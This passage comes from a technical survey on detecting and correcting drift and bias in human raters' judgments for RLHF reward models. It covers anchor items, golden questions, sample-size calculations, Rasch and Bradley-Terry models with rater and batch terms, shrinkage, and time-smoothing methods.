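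Raters should see the outputs in random order and without version labels. The prompts need mixing as well, or a shift to harder prompts will look like raters becoming stricter. A team can do this by running the old policy on new prompts and the new policy on old ones, which means keeping the old model and paying raters to judge outputs that users no longer see. Those judgments help less in keeping the reward model accurate on the current policy, so limiting them to a small fixed share of the total, perhaps one in ten, may be a sensible compromise.

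Mixing old and new outputs can itself change how raters judge. Version 1's outputs may get lower scores because they now appear beside better ones. In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment with the virtual dog, people gave the same step different feedback depending on what the dog had done before, which suggests that this is a real risk. Some sessions with only old outputs would show how much the newer outputs affect the old ones' scores.

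### Repeat anchor items blind

An anchor item is an output or pair of outputs that raters judge again in later periods. Its quality cannot change, so a lasting change in its ratings must come from the judging. This holds even without a correct formula for quality, so anchors are the best protection against a misspecified reward model.

Close pairs are the most sensitive to drift, because a rise of 0.40 in the log-odds moves a choice probability of 50% to 60%, but one of 95% only to 97%. The set should include pairs where the longer output is better, pairs where it is worse, and pairs whose outputs are equal in length. If raters came to prefer longer outputs, their choices would then shift towards the longer output, whereas if they became less consistent, every choice probability would move closer to 50%.

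A rater who remembers an anchor pair may repeat the old answer, which hides any drift. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants judged pairs again after three days and may well have remembered some of them, since the questions came from their own ChatGPT history. Longer gaps between judgments and swapping the order of the two responses help. A safer design divides raters into random groups and gives each anchor to a different group in each period, so that nobody judges it twice. This measures drift in the panel as a whole rather than in each person.

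Raters may also recognise anchors as checks, for example because the outputs look dated, and rate them more carefully than other items. Replacing a few anchors in each period reduces this problem, but distant periods must then be compared through a chain of links between adjacent periods, and the errors in those links accumulate. If each link has a standard error of 2 percentage points, a chain of twelve independent links has a standard error of about 7 points.

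A changed answer to an anchor is also not enough to tell why the rater changed it. Ghafouri and colleagues found some accidental repeats in the PRISM dataset. One annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that just repeated the prompt, and the researchers took the 47 as a sign of careless reading. Among the inconsistent cases they classified, they attributed only one (2%) to genuine instability in preferences. Collecting repeated ratings therefore requires enough raters and items to distinguish a shared direction of change from individual inconsistencies.

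### Add independently adjudicated items

Anchors measure how much raters' judgments have changed, but not which judgments are correct. An independent expert panel can supply that standard. Suppose the panel decides that length should not count, and judges the two outputs in each of a set of pairs equally good even though one is longer by one unit. If raters choose the longer output 60% of the time, their length bias is about 0.40 in log-odds. The panel's judgments therefore make it possible to estimate the level of the bias as well as its change, while raters' comparisons alone leave the level undetermined.

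Many teams already use a simpler version called golden questions, checks with known answers hidden among ordinary items. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say the answers should be nearly certain and the questions should look like the rest of the work. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred, because annotators can game a smaller set. To find candidates, they select the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, and experts can then filter the list. On most of six datasets, one reward model agreed with the human labels for more than 90% of the pairs in the tenth it was most confident about.

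Liu and colleagues compared golden questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option, in a test with 90 online annotators. For each type, they measured the difference in accuracy on ordinary items between annotators who passed every check and those who failed at least one. The difference was larger with golden questions, so these were better at identifying careful annotators.

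Questions with nearly certain answers catch careless raters, but they can be poor at measuring a change in taste because those answers barely move when raters' criteria drift, as the 95% pair shows. Choosing items by a reward model's confidence is also risky if the model has already learned a bias toward longer outputs, because it will be most confident about pairs where the longer output wins. A team measuring drift also needs close pairs, chosen by experts without help from the reward model.

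Expert time makes this step expensive, and experts can drift too, so they should re-judge some of their old items. Paid annotators may also adapt to the checks. In Liu and colleagues' theoretical model, annotators reduce their effort as the test becomes more reliable, so extra questions help less than ordinary statistics would predict.

### Bring in fresh raters

New raters help separate the effects of experience from those of the calendar date. Suppose that in week 20 the original raters favour longer outputs on the anchors. If new raters judge the anchors as the original raters did in week 0, experience is the more likely cause. If the new raters also favour longer outputs, the cause is more likely to be tied to the date, such as revised instructions or the public's growing familiarity with chatbots.

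This reasoning assumes that the newcomers resemble the original raters at the same stage. A rater's weeks of experience equal the current week minus the starting week, so if each group of recruits can start with a different standard, no amount of data will separate steady trends in experience, date and starting week. Demographers call this the age-period-cohort problem. Recruiting through the same channels makes the assumption more plausible. Counting experience in judgments instead of weeks helps separate these trends if people work at different speeds.

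New raters cost money to recruit and train, and their early judgments may be unstable. In the classroom study by Casabianca and colleagues, observers' severity drifted fastest in their first days. New raters trained by current ones may also learn the drifted standard, so agreement between the two groups would be weak evidence against drift.

### How many judgments are enough

A small set of anchors can miss a substantial drift. Suppose a team wants to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in how often raters choose the longer output. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size), the number of judgments needed in each period is roughly

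n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is 0.50 and p₁ is 0.60. This comes to 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 384, and a slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the team needs about 390 judgments in each period. Halving the rise to 5 points roughly quadruples the requirement, to nearly 1,600.

The team in the earlier example collects only 100 comparisons a week. It could pool the first four weeks and the last four, but preferences keep changing during those weeks, so the expected difference would shrink from 10 points to about 8, even if every pair differed by one unit of length. Detecting that difference takes around 550 judgments in each period, and the team would have 400.

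These figures assume independent judgments, but a rater who likes long answers will tend to keep choosing them. The usual correction, the Kish design effect, multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between one rater's judgments. If each rater gives 20 judgments and ρ is 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and the requirement rises from 390 to about 760 judgments from 38 raters. That would have been 14% of Llama 2's first batch and 0.3% of its last, so measuring drift takes a much larger share of the judgments early in a project than later.

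### Bias that raters share

Hiring more raters reduces random error but leaves a shared bias in place. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's audit framework, from 2026, uses a simple formula for this. Let f be the fraction of judgments that people make in an altered state, such as prolonged stress, and let δ be the effect of that state on the chance of preferring a response. If the chance is otherwise p₀, the pooled chance becomes

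p₀ + fδ.

When f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, the shift is 3 percentage points regardless of the number of raters, even if they all judge independently.

Correlation between raters leaves the average shift unchanged but makes it harder to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where the correlation within each group is 0.1. If each rater gives one judgment, the 1,000 judgments carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The margin of error is then about 14 points either way, which is too wide to detect a 3-point shift. The value of 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has measured this correlation directly among RLHF raters.

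A shift that small can still affect the policy. If raters choose a response 53% of the time instead of 50%, the difference in reward rises by 0.12. In an idealised version of RLHF, this multiplies the odds of that response by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. When λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained strain come to favour responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. Their framework is still a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Public evidence of such strain comes mainly from content moderation, and little of it concerns people who compare model outputs.

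Their most direct prediction is that this preference grows with a rater's total exposure to distressing content, but testing it requires records that outsiders cannot get. They also predict that the trained models will offer this validation mostly on prompts about trauma or loneliness and much less on neutral ones. A planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model, on 200 prompts. It would test whether the proposed measures work, not whether raters' states caused any differences.

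Developers could test the hypothesis more directly with their own logs. If judgments stayed stable over time after accounting for prompt topic, model version and instruction changes, the hypothesis would be weaker. The comparison group has to come from outside the raters' shared conditions, for example from another vendor whose workers have not handled distressing material, because held-out comparisons from the same raters contain the same bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest experiments that compare judgments under neutral and stressful conditions, which would need ethical review.

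## Estimating a bias term for each rater and each batch

When raters score enough of the same items, a statistical model can estimate how far each rater and each batch departs from the rest, and a developer can then exclude those differences from the reward. The method works best for differences in how harshly raters score. It can also track changes in their criteria, such as a growing preference for long answers, but any bias that all raters share stays in the reward unless outside evidence establishes its size.

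### Correcting scores for severity

The usual model for scores is the many-facet Rasch model, where a facet is anything that affects a score, such as the rater or the marking criterion. For each category k on the rating scale, the model gives the odds that a rater chooses k over the category just below it:

ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − κ − α − τ(k).

Here θ is the quality of the work, κ is the difficulty of the criterion, and α is the severity of the rater. The threshold τ(k) is the quality at which an average rater, using an average criterion, is equally likely to choose k or k − 1. All four are in log-odds, so one unit of severity cancels one unit of quality. Adding a constant to every θ and every α would not change the probability of any rating, so Eckes's guide for the Council of Europe sets the average severity and the average difficulty to zero. The thresholds also sum to zero.

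The guide's data come from the writing exam with 18 raters described earlier, which used a scale from 2 to 5. One examinee had the bad luck to get the two most severe raters, with severities of 2.09 and 2.40. Their six marks averaged 4.33, which rounds to a final level of 4. The model put the quality of the writing at 5.38, and the threshold between 4 and 5 at 3.70. On an average criterion, the log-odds of a 5 rather than a 4 are then

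- 5.38 − 2.40 − 3.70 = −0.72 from the most severe rater, a 33% chance
- 5.38 − 3.70 = 1.68 from an average rater, an 84% chance.

The same calculation over all four categories gives an expected score of 4.84 from an average rater, which rounds to 5. Corrections like this changed the final level of 53 examinees, or 17.3% of the sample.

The corrected score is uncertain. The estimate of this examinee's quality is based on six marks and has a standard error of 0.81. If the true value were two standard errors lower, the expected score would be about 4.5, on the boundary between levels. The correction is also relative to these 18 raters, so if the whole panel were too harsh, every corrected score would still be too low. Eckes suggests using benchmark ratings in that case.

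The same model works for language-model outputs. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to ratings of summaries, separately for human and AI raters. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to nine language models that rated hate speech and found that they differed from human raters both in severity and in how they used the scale. Separate thresholds for each rater can represent patterns that a single severity term cannot, such as avoiding the top and bottom categories, but they take more data to estimate. Eckes cites a rule of thumb of at least 30 observations per rater and 10 per category.

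### Severity that changes during scoring

To let severity change over time, an analyst adds two terms, where j is the rater and t is the period:

ln[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − κ − α(j) − π(t) − φ(j, t) − τ(k).

The term π(t) is a shift in severity that the whole panel shares in period t, and φ(j, t) is rater j's additional shift in that period. Suppose a rater's usual severity is 0.5. If the panel becomes 0.2 stricter in June and this rater becomes another 0.3 stricter, the rater's severity in June is 1.0. A model with π but no φ would miss the rater's own change, because it applies the same shift to every rater. Estimating π requires anchor items or other links between periods.

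In *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford (2001) named several types of change in how raters score. Primacy and recency effects are changes in severity during scoring. Differential centrality and extremism are changes in how much a rater uses the middle or the ends of the scale. Practice makes a rater more accurate, and fatigue makes a rater less accurate.

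In simulated data, their Rasch procedures helped identify raters with the first two types of change, particularly when the effects were moderate or large. They were much worse at detecting practice and fatigue, where the chance of detection passed 50% only for very large effects. False alarms stayed near the expected rate throughout. Practice and fatigue were probably harder to detect because the model has a term for severity but none for accuracy, so a rater's fatigue changes only the size of the unexplained errors. Stable severity terms are therefore little evidence that raters are not tiring.

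### The equivalent model for comparisons

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that real data often violate the assumptions of the standard Bradley-Terry model, which include the absence of annotator effects. A version with such effects gives the log-odds that rater j, working in batch t, prefers output A to output B as

β(j, t) × [r(A) − r(B)] + b(j, t) × x + w(j, t) × [ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)].

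The reward r is what the developer wants to keep. The slope β and the position lean b mean the same as before, and x is 1 if the rater saw A first and −1 if the rater saw B first. The last term is the extra weight that this rater gives to length in this batch. Other features, such as emojis or a friendly tone, would each get their own weight.

Few projects have enough data to estimate these numbers separately for every rater in every batch. A simpler version splits each number into a rater part and a batch part. For length, w(j, t) = u(j) + d(t), where u(j) is rater j's lasting taste and d(t) is a shift that everyone in batch t shares.

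Severity cancels in comparisons, so a model of comparisons has no counterpart to α, π and φ. Prompt difficulty also cancels, as long as both outputs answer the same prompt. The slope, the position term and the feature weights remain.

Interpreting the estimates requires two conventions. The first is that the slopes must average 1, which fixes the scale of the rewards. Liu and colleagues read a rater's slope as a level of commitment, with 1 for the standard model and 0 for someone who answers at random. The second is a zero point for the feature weights, which determines which preference the reward model recovers.

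### Biased answers or unreliable ones

An older approach treats biased raters as unreliable. CrowdBT, a model from 2013, gives each worker a reliability η between 0 and 1, and sets the chance of choosing A to

η × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η) × σ(r(B) − r(A)).

A rater who always picks the left output gets an η near 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the formula gives 50% whatever the scores are, so the model ignores that rater's answers. This keeps biased answers from affecting the scores, but it also discards the useful answers of a rater who is biased only some of the time.

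In *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) proposed factorBT, a model for recovering the useful answers. In this model, each worker judges on the merits with some probability and otherwise reacts to irrelevant features such as position or background design. They tested it on 13,856 comparisons in which 624 workers said which of two passages was harder to read. When they added simulated workers who always chose the first passage, until these equaled the real workers in number, only factorBT's ranking stayed stable.

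Modelling the bias did not always help. In a test with search results, Bugakova and colleagues added some workers who always chose the left side and others who always chose the same search engine. CrowdBT has no terms for either bias, but it looked more stable than factorBT on this mixture.

Both models also fit criteria drift less well than the additive formula does. A rater who has come to prefer long answers still cares about accuracy and weighs the two together in every judgment. In factorBT, the same rater would judge some pairs entirely on quality and others entirely on length. When one output is far better, a slight preference for length hardly matters under the additive formula, but under factorBT length would still decide a fixed share of such pairs.

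### Offsets and slopes in a panel of clinicians

In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) show how bias terms work in a small dataset. They wrote questions about psychiatric practice, some deliberately ambiguous, each with five possible answers. Eight clinicians rated the answers, giving each one its own score from 0 to 100. The researchers collected 657 sets of five scores across 57 questions and turned each set into comparisons between answers, dropping ties.

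For clinician a, the chance of preferring answer i to answer j was

σ(γ(a) + α(a) × [r(i) − r(j)]),

where γ is an offset and α here is a slope. The researchers limited offsets to between −3 and 3 and slopes to between 0.5 and 2, so that no clinician's terms could reach an extreme in order to explain contradictory answers. They also added penalties to the loss, one proportional to γ² and one to (1 − α)². These pull every clinician towards an offset of 0 and a slope of 1, which is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The scores for each question had to sum to zero. Removing the limits made no significant difference to the results.

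The final preference probabilities use only the answer scores, without the offsets and slopes. As a check, the researchers looked at where the model ranked the answer that the question's creator had marked as best. The model always ranked it in the top three, while the ordinary model sometimes ranked it last. The researchers call this test less than ideal, partly because the questions were meant to have several defensible answers.

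The offsets are hard to interpret. All eight were positive, which Lamparth and colleagues take as a sign that clinicians tended to prefer one answer to all the others. But a positive offset in a comparison favours whichever answer comes first in the formula. If two answers are equally good and γ is 1, the first has a 73% chance of winning, whichever answer that is. The clinicians saw all five answers together in random order, so neither answer in a pair was consistently first for them. The positive offsets could therefore reflect the order in which the analysis listed each pair, for instance if the winner tended to come first. Tying the offset to a recorded screen position, as x does in the formula above, avoids this problem.

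### Shrinking noisy estimates towards the group

A rater with few judgments can seem to have an extreme bias by chance. Shrinkage reduces this problem by moving each estimate towards the group mean, and it moves the least certain estimates furthest:

adjusted estimate = group mean + [V / (V + SE²)] × (raw estimate − group mean).

V is the variance of the true biases across raters, and SE is the standard error of the raw estimate. A squared penalty in the loss has much the same effect, and a stronger penalty corresponds to a smaller V.

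Suppose raters' weights on length have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.30, so the variance V is 0.09. Three raters each have a raw estimate of 0.80. If the outputs in each pair are nearly equal in quality and their difference in length has a variance of 1, the standard error of a rater's estimate after n comparisons is about 2/√n.

| Comparisons by the rater | Standard error | Share of the departure kept | Adjusted weight |
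|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | 31% | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 69% | 0.62 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.74 |

With 20 comparisons, most of the apparent bias is probably noise. With 400, the rater very likely does favour long answers more than most.

Shrinkage is less helpful for batches when preferences drift slowly. In the running example, the weight on length rises from 0 to 0.40 over 21 weekly batches of 100 comparisons. Each batch's estimated weight has a standard error of about 0.20, but the true weights have a standard deviation of only 0.12. The formula therefore keeps 27% of each batch's departure from the average, and the estimated rise shrinks from 0.40 to about 0.11, which a developer could easily mistake for no drift. The formula ignores the order of the batches, so it cannot use the fact that week 20 should resemble week 19 more than week 1.

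### Adding the terms to a neural reward model

In a neural reward model, a network reads the prompt and one output and produces the reward r. The rater and batch terms can sit outside the network, as a short list of numbers for each rater and each batch. For every comparison in training, the program

1. runs the network on both outputs and subtracts one reward from the other
2. looks up the terms for that rater and batch, and works out the log-odds of the rater's choice
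3. computes the usual loss, −log σ, plus the penalties on the terms
4. adjusts the network and the terms together to reduce the total.

When the network later scores a new output, there is no comparison or rater, so the developer sets the slope to 1 and drops the position term. The developer normally also sets the rater and batch weights on length to zero, which is their average if the terms are centred, so the score is just the network's reward. To apply the latest standard instead, the developer can add back the last batch's weight and score each output as r + d(20) × ℓ.

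Dropping the bias terms after training removes only the bias they captured. The network reads the whole text, so it can still learn to reward length. It can also learn to associate each batch's rating standard with the style of that batch's outputs. The network and the batch terms can then fit the same pattern, and the penalties influence which of them does. If the penalty on batch terms is strong and the network is flexible, more of the drift ends up in the reward.

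Some methods try to make the network robust without rater terms. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, limited how much the network's internal representation could vary between inputs, then combined several networks and gave more weight to the confident ones. They tested this on simulated robots with 100 artificial annotators per task, who differed in consistency, error rate and short-sightedness. The method outperformed an existing one that had no such protection. But none of the annotators changed over time, so the result provides little evidence about drift. The method also doesn't estimate which raters are biased or in which direction.

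### What remains in the reward in the length example

Suppose the team in the running example fits one common weight on length, which stays in the reward, plus a departure d(t) for each batch. The team's choice of convention then decides how much of the raters' taste for length stays in the reward:

| Convention | Average estimate of the weight left in the reward | Standard error | Target preference |
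|---|---|---|---|
| Batch terms average zero | 0.20 | 0.04 | Time average |
| Batch 0 has no bias | 0 | 0.20 | Stable, if batch 0 really was unbiased |
| Batch 20 has no bias | 0.40 | 0.20 | Latest |

When the batch terms are centred on zero, the reward keeps a length weight of about 0.20. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model gives the same result here, so the 21 extra terms reveal the drift but don't remove any of its average effect. They would make more difference if the batches varied in size as much as those for *Llama 2*, because centred terms with little or no penalty give every batch equal weight, whatever its size.

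Using batch 0 as the reference recovers the stable weight of 0 on average, but with much less precision. The weight in the reward depends on the 100 comparisons in that batch. Later comparisons only measure how far raters have moved since then, so collecting more of them would not help. With a standard error of 0.20, about one project in six would get a weight above 0.20 by chance, which is worse than the bias the correction was meant to remove. A team that expects to use the first batch as its reference should make that batch large. Halving the standard error to 0.10 would require 400 comparisons.

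The method also depends on the first batch being unbiased. New raters may start with a strong preference for long answers and lose it as they learn to spot padding. In that case, the first batch would be the worst batch to use as a reference, and an independent panel's judgments would be better.

Penalising the batch terms can change the reference without the team noticing. If a team penalises the square of every batch term and leaves the common weight free, the terms sum to zero at the best fit, just as if the team had centred them. Fixing batch 0 at zero and penalising the others doesn't solve this. With a penalty matched to the spread of weights in this example, the common weight still comes out at about 0.20, because putting some weight on length in the reward lets the other 20 terms stay small. A team that wants the first batch's standard has to leave the later terms nearly unpenalised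 and accept noisier estimates.

### Comparing scores given seconds apart

A developer who has scores can remove a drifting offset without estimating it. If a score equals the output's quality plus an offset that changes slowly, subtracting one score from another given close to it in time cancels almost all of the offset. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) applies this idea to live human feedback for a learning agent.

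Their data came from an earlier study in which 50 people watched agents learn three simple games: Bowling, Find Treasure and Hide and Seek. Each person gave feedback on a continuous scale from −1 to 1, for five minutes in Bowling and ten in the other two. That study's method, GUIDE, trains a network to predict the scores directly, and the network then replaces the person for the rest of the training.

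Pref-GUIDE first turns the scores into comparisons. Within each window of ten consecutive scores, about five seconds, it compares every clip of behaviour with every other, making 45 pairs. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the feedback range, it labels the pair a tie. It then trains a separate Bradley-Terry reward model on each person's labels.

The window limits the effect of a slow offset because the offset barely changes within it. Suppose a rater grows steadily stricter and, after ten minutes, scores the same behaviour 0.4 lower. Within five seconds the change is only about 0.003, far below the tie margin of 0.10 for someone who uses the whole scale. Comparing a clip from the first minute with one from the last would leave nearly all of the 0.4 in the data.

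Ji and Chen used each reward model to keep training an agent after the person had left, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the other games. For the 15 people with the highest scores on cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE's agents did better than GUIDE's in all three games. Removing either the window or the tie margin made performance noticeably worse. But with all 50 people, Pref-GUIDE did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Ji and Chen blame noisy feedback from some of the additional people, which is plausible because the difference between two noisy scores is noisier than either score alone.

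A second version reduces this noise by voting. Each person's reward model labels the pairs from everyone else's sessions, and the average vote becomes a new label between 0 and 1. Agents trained on these labels did best overall, both with all 50 people and with the top 15. In Find Treasure and Hide and Seek, they also beat agents trained on an expert-designed reward. Pooling everyone's comparisons into a single model did worse in those two games. Voting cannot remove a drift that most people share, because it would shift most of the votes in the same direction.

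Short windows also don't remove criteria drift. Ji and Chen give the example of a person who praises exploration early in training but penalises it later, when the agent should be heading for the target. Comparisons from the first minute would favour exploration, and those from the last minute would favour going straight to the target. Each set is consistent on its own, but one reward model trained on both recovers something like their average. Short windows also hide the agent's slow improvement along with the drift they do remove, since two clips five seconds apart show about the same skill.

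For language models, the equivalent is to build comparisons only from scores that one rater gave to answers to the same prompt in one sitting. This removes the effect of rater severity but none of the other biases.

### Too few judgments per rater

Rater terms need more data than many projects collect from each person. Bugakova and colleagues simulated 100 workers who each made about 40 comparisons, then fitted the same formula they had used to generate the data. The workers' estimated reactions to two irrelevant features correlated at only 0.50 and 0.47 with their true reactions. Real raters' reactions would be harder to estimate, because nobody knows the right formula for them.

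Fitting a separate term for each rater in each batch is worse. If 20 raters share the running example's 100 weekly comparisons, each makes five a week. The standard error of one rater's weight on length in one week is then about 0.9, more than twice the entire drift over 21 batches. With so few comparisons, adding one term for each rater to one term for each batch is a better choice, although it assumes that all raters drift by the same amount.

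### Raters who judge different material

When raters are assigned work of differing quality, their average marks can misrepresent how severe they are. In Eckes's exam data, Raters 9 and 10 gave similar average marks (3.39 and 3.48), but their fitted severities were 1.21 and −1.02. Rater 10 was much more lenient but had weaker essays to mark. Subtracting each rater's average mark would have removed real differences in essay quality.

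Comparisons have the same problem with features. Suppose some raters judge only programming questions, where length should have a weight of 0.50 because longer answers include working code, and the rest judge only casual chat, where length should have no weight. None of the raters is biased. A model with one common weight on length and a term for each rater would estimate a common weight of 0.25, with rater terms of +0.25 and −0.25. Dropping the rater terms then makes the weight on length too low for programming answers and too high for chat answers. A network that reads the prompt could learn the right weight for each topic, but the rater terms would explain the same choices equally well. Assigning questions to raters at random prevents this. Where programming questions need specialists, a few raters who can judge both topics would help show whether the difference lies in the raters or in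 the questions.

If a new policy's long answers really are more useful, the batch terms can absorb that difference in quality. Dropping the terms then makes the reward model worse.

### Differences that should stay

Even a perfectly estimated rater term may reflect a legitimate difference in judgment rather than an error to remove. Lamparth and colleagues assumed that most differences between their clinicians were legitimate, since some experts accept a wider range of answers than others. That was one reason they limited the offsets and slopes. A reward model that removes every rater's deviation from the average recovers the preferences of an average rater, who may not resemble anyone on the panel.

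These terms also cannot represent some disagreements. Raheja and Pochhi point out that people's preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, when different qualities decide different comparisons. Ignoring position, the formula gives each output a single score for each rater in each batch, and single scores cannot produce a cycle. A rater with cyclic preferences will therefore look inconsistent, and the model will give that rater a low slope, even though the rater might give the same answers every time.

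## Fitting preferences that move gradually or change suddenly

Models that use the order of the batches can follow drift with much less noise than separate batch terms, which ignore that order. Some of these models assume that preferences move gradually, and others that they stay fixed between a few sudden changes. Either kind can mislead when the other's assumption is true. Statisticians built most of these models to rank sports teams, so a developer has to adapt them for raters.

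### From moving teams to moving raters

The dynamic Bradley-Terry model gives every item a score that changes over time. If g(i, t) is the strength of team i at time t, the log-odds that team i beats team j are

g(i, t) − g(j, t).

Smoothing over time suits basketball, where a team gets better or worse and plays dozens of games a season. In preference data, the outputs stay fixed while the raters change, and most pairs get only one judgment. An output that appears in only one comparison has either won or lost it, so its best-fitting score is plus or minus infinity. Smoothing cannot fix that, because there are no other judgments of the output to use.

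Time therefore has to enter through the terms that describe the raters. For the weight on length, the log-odds of choosing A over B become

r(A) − r(B) + w(t) × [ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)],

where the reward r stays the same and only w moves. The slope and the position lean could move in the same way. Statisticians have studied this version less. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* covers time-varying scores for items but sets aside differences between judges, because much of the statistical theory for them is still missing.

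*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) lists experience, attention and emotional state among the influences on a judge's choice. These have the same value for both outputs in a comparison, so they would cancel if a model added them to each score. They can matter only in combination with something that differs between the outputs, for example if tiredness raises the weight a judge gives to length. The same applies to the date if a developer gives it to the reward network as an input.

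Anchor items are an exception. Raters judge them repeatedly, so the sports model works on them unchanged.

### Smoothing comparisons over time

Kernel smoothing estimates the preference at a given date from all the comparisons, giving the most weight to those made near that date. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the usual assumption of a stable preference is reasonable when raters' states vary little across the data. A short smoothing window is meant to keep that variation small among the comparisons that get the most weight.

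The method of Bong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, has three steps. For each date of interest, they

1. weight every match by its distance in time from that date
2. fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the weighted results
3. rank the teams by their fitted scores.

A common weight for a match k weeks away is exp(−k²/2h²), where h is the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of five weeks, a match in the same week has a weight of 1, one five weeks away has 0.61, and one ten weeks away has 0.14.

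To track changes in raters over time, a developer would fit w(t) instead of item scores in the second step. The quality network should stay the same for all dates, because otherwise it can absorb part of the drift.

The bandwidth controls a trade-off between noise and blurring. In the running example, smoothing the weekly estimates of the weight on length gives roughly these results:

| Bandwidth | Average estimate for week 10 (true value 0.20) | Average estimate for week 20 (true value 0.40) | Standard error for week 20 |
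|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 5 weeks | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 10 weeks | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

The estimate for week 10 is unbiased because the lower weights before it balance the higher weights after it. The estimate for week 20 can use only earlier weeks, when the weights were lower, so it is always too low. The latest preference is therefore the hardest to estimate, and it is often the one a developer most wants to know.

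Bong and colleagues prove that their estimates converge on the best-fitting scores even when the Bradley-Terry model is not exactly right. The proof assumes that win probabilities change at a limited rate and that the schedule of matches is fairly even. Ignoring logarithmic terms, halving the error takes eight times as much data, whereas it takes four times as much when scores never change.

They also tested the method on simulated data with 50 teams and 50 dates, where each pair played once on each date. Its estimated ranks were off by 2.29 places on average, compared with 3.75 for an ordinary model. When the data did not follow a Bradley-Terry model, the errors rose to 5.48 places for the method and 10.70 for the ordinary model. The ordinary model did worse partly because its estimates changed erratically from date to date, as estimates also do when each batch has its own term.

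Smoothing barely improved predictions of individual results, though. Both models got 37% of held-out matches wrong in the first test and 49% in the second. A developer who checks only how often a reward model correctly predicts raters' choices could miss an improvement in the estimated preferences.

Bong and colleagues choose the bandwidth by leaving out one match at a time and predicting it from the rest. Each prediction uses later matches as well as earlier ones, so the method suits estimates of the past. To estimate the latest preference, it makes more sense to test each bandwidth on comparisons made after those used for fitting.

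### A faster spectral version

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, replace the repeated model fitting with a matrix calculation. For every pair of items, they compute the kernel-weighted share of comparisons that each item won. These shares define a random walk that is more likely to move from an item to one that often beats it. An item's estimated strength is the share of time the walk spends on it in the long run.

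For n items, at least M comparisons of each pair and a bandwidth h, the relative error is at most about

C₁ / √(nMh) + C₂h²,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first part is noise and the second is blurring. Doubling the bandwidth divides the noise by 1.4 but multiplies the blurring by four. The best bandwidth is proportional to (nM)^(−1/5), so with 32 times as much data it would be half as wide and the error a quarter as large. The formula holds for dates inside the period and for strengths that change smoothly. It has no term for a steady slope, which cancels in the middle of a series but not at the end.

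In simulations, the spectral method was about as accurate as the weighted likelihood method and much faster. It can also update its estimates exactly when a new comparison is added, without refitting from scratch.

Tian and colleagues predicted the winners of 3,690 professional basketball games over three seasons, using only earlier games. A version of the model that ignored time was correct for 59.3% of games. Accuracy was 63.0%, 63.4% and 63.8% with bandwidths of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 season, and 61.7% with a bandwidth of 1.5 seasons. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the choice of bandwidth mattered little up to one season, but ignoring time lowered accuracy by about four points.

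The method is harder to use for reward models because it needs repeated comparisons of the same items and cannot use features such as length. It could track scores for a set of anchor items, but it cannot score a new output. The likelihood version can score new outputs because its weights work with any model that has a training loss.

### Letting preferences take a random walk

Another way to link periods is to assume that a rater's standard in one period equals the standard in the previous period plus a random step. Statisticians call this a random walk. A Bayesian version of the many-facet Rasch model applies it to severity:

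severity of rater j in period t = severity of rater j in period t − 1 + a step with standard deviation σ(j).

Each rater has a separate σ(j), which measures how much their severity drifts over time. A value near zero means severity barely moves. The model also starts from an assumption about how large these values usually are, which matters most when there are few scores.

In simulations with 5 or 10 raters and 3 or 5 periods, this model estimated severity more accurately than one that treated each period's severity as independent, especially when data were scarce. On a scale where examinees' abilities had a standard deviation of 1, linking the periods reduced the typical error in severity by 0.079 when every rater scored every examinee, by 0.089 with three raters per examinee, and by 0.124 with two.

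The starting assumption can also distort the estimates. When it strongly favoured stable raters, the model smoothed out real changes in severity. Even stable raters seemed to fluctuate when it allowed large steps or treated the periods as independent.

A test with real essays gave similar support. Ten raters marked 134 student essays over four days, and researchers asked extra raters to become stricter, more lenient, or alternate between the two. The model recovered all three patterns and fitted the data better than the version that treated periods as independent, even after a penalty for complexity. Some of the ordinary raters also drifted. One changed severity every day, and another grew more lenient over the first three days.

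A rater's severity cancels out when they compare two responses, so the random walk has to apply to a feature weight, the slope or the position lean. When there are few judgments per rater, a sensible start would be one random walk shared by the whole panel and a fixed term for each rater.

### A random-walk filter for the length example

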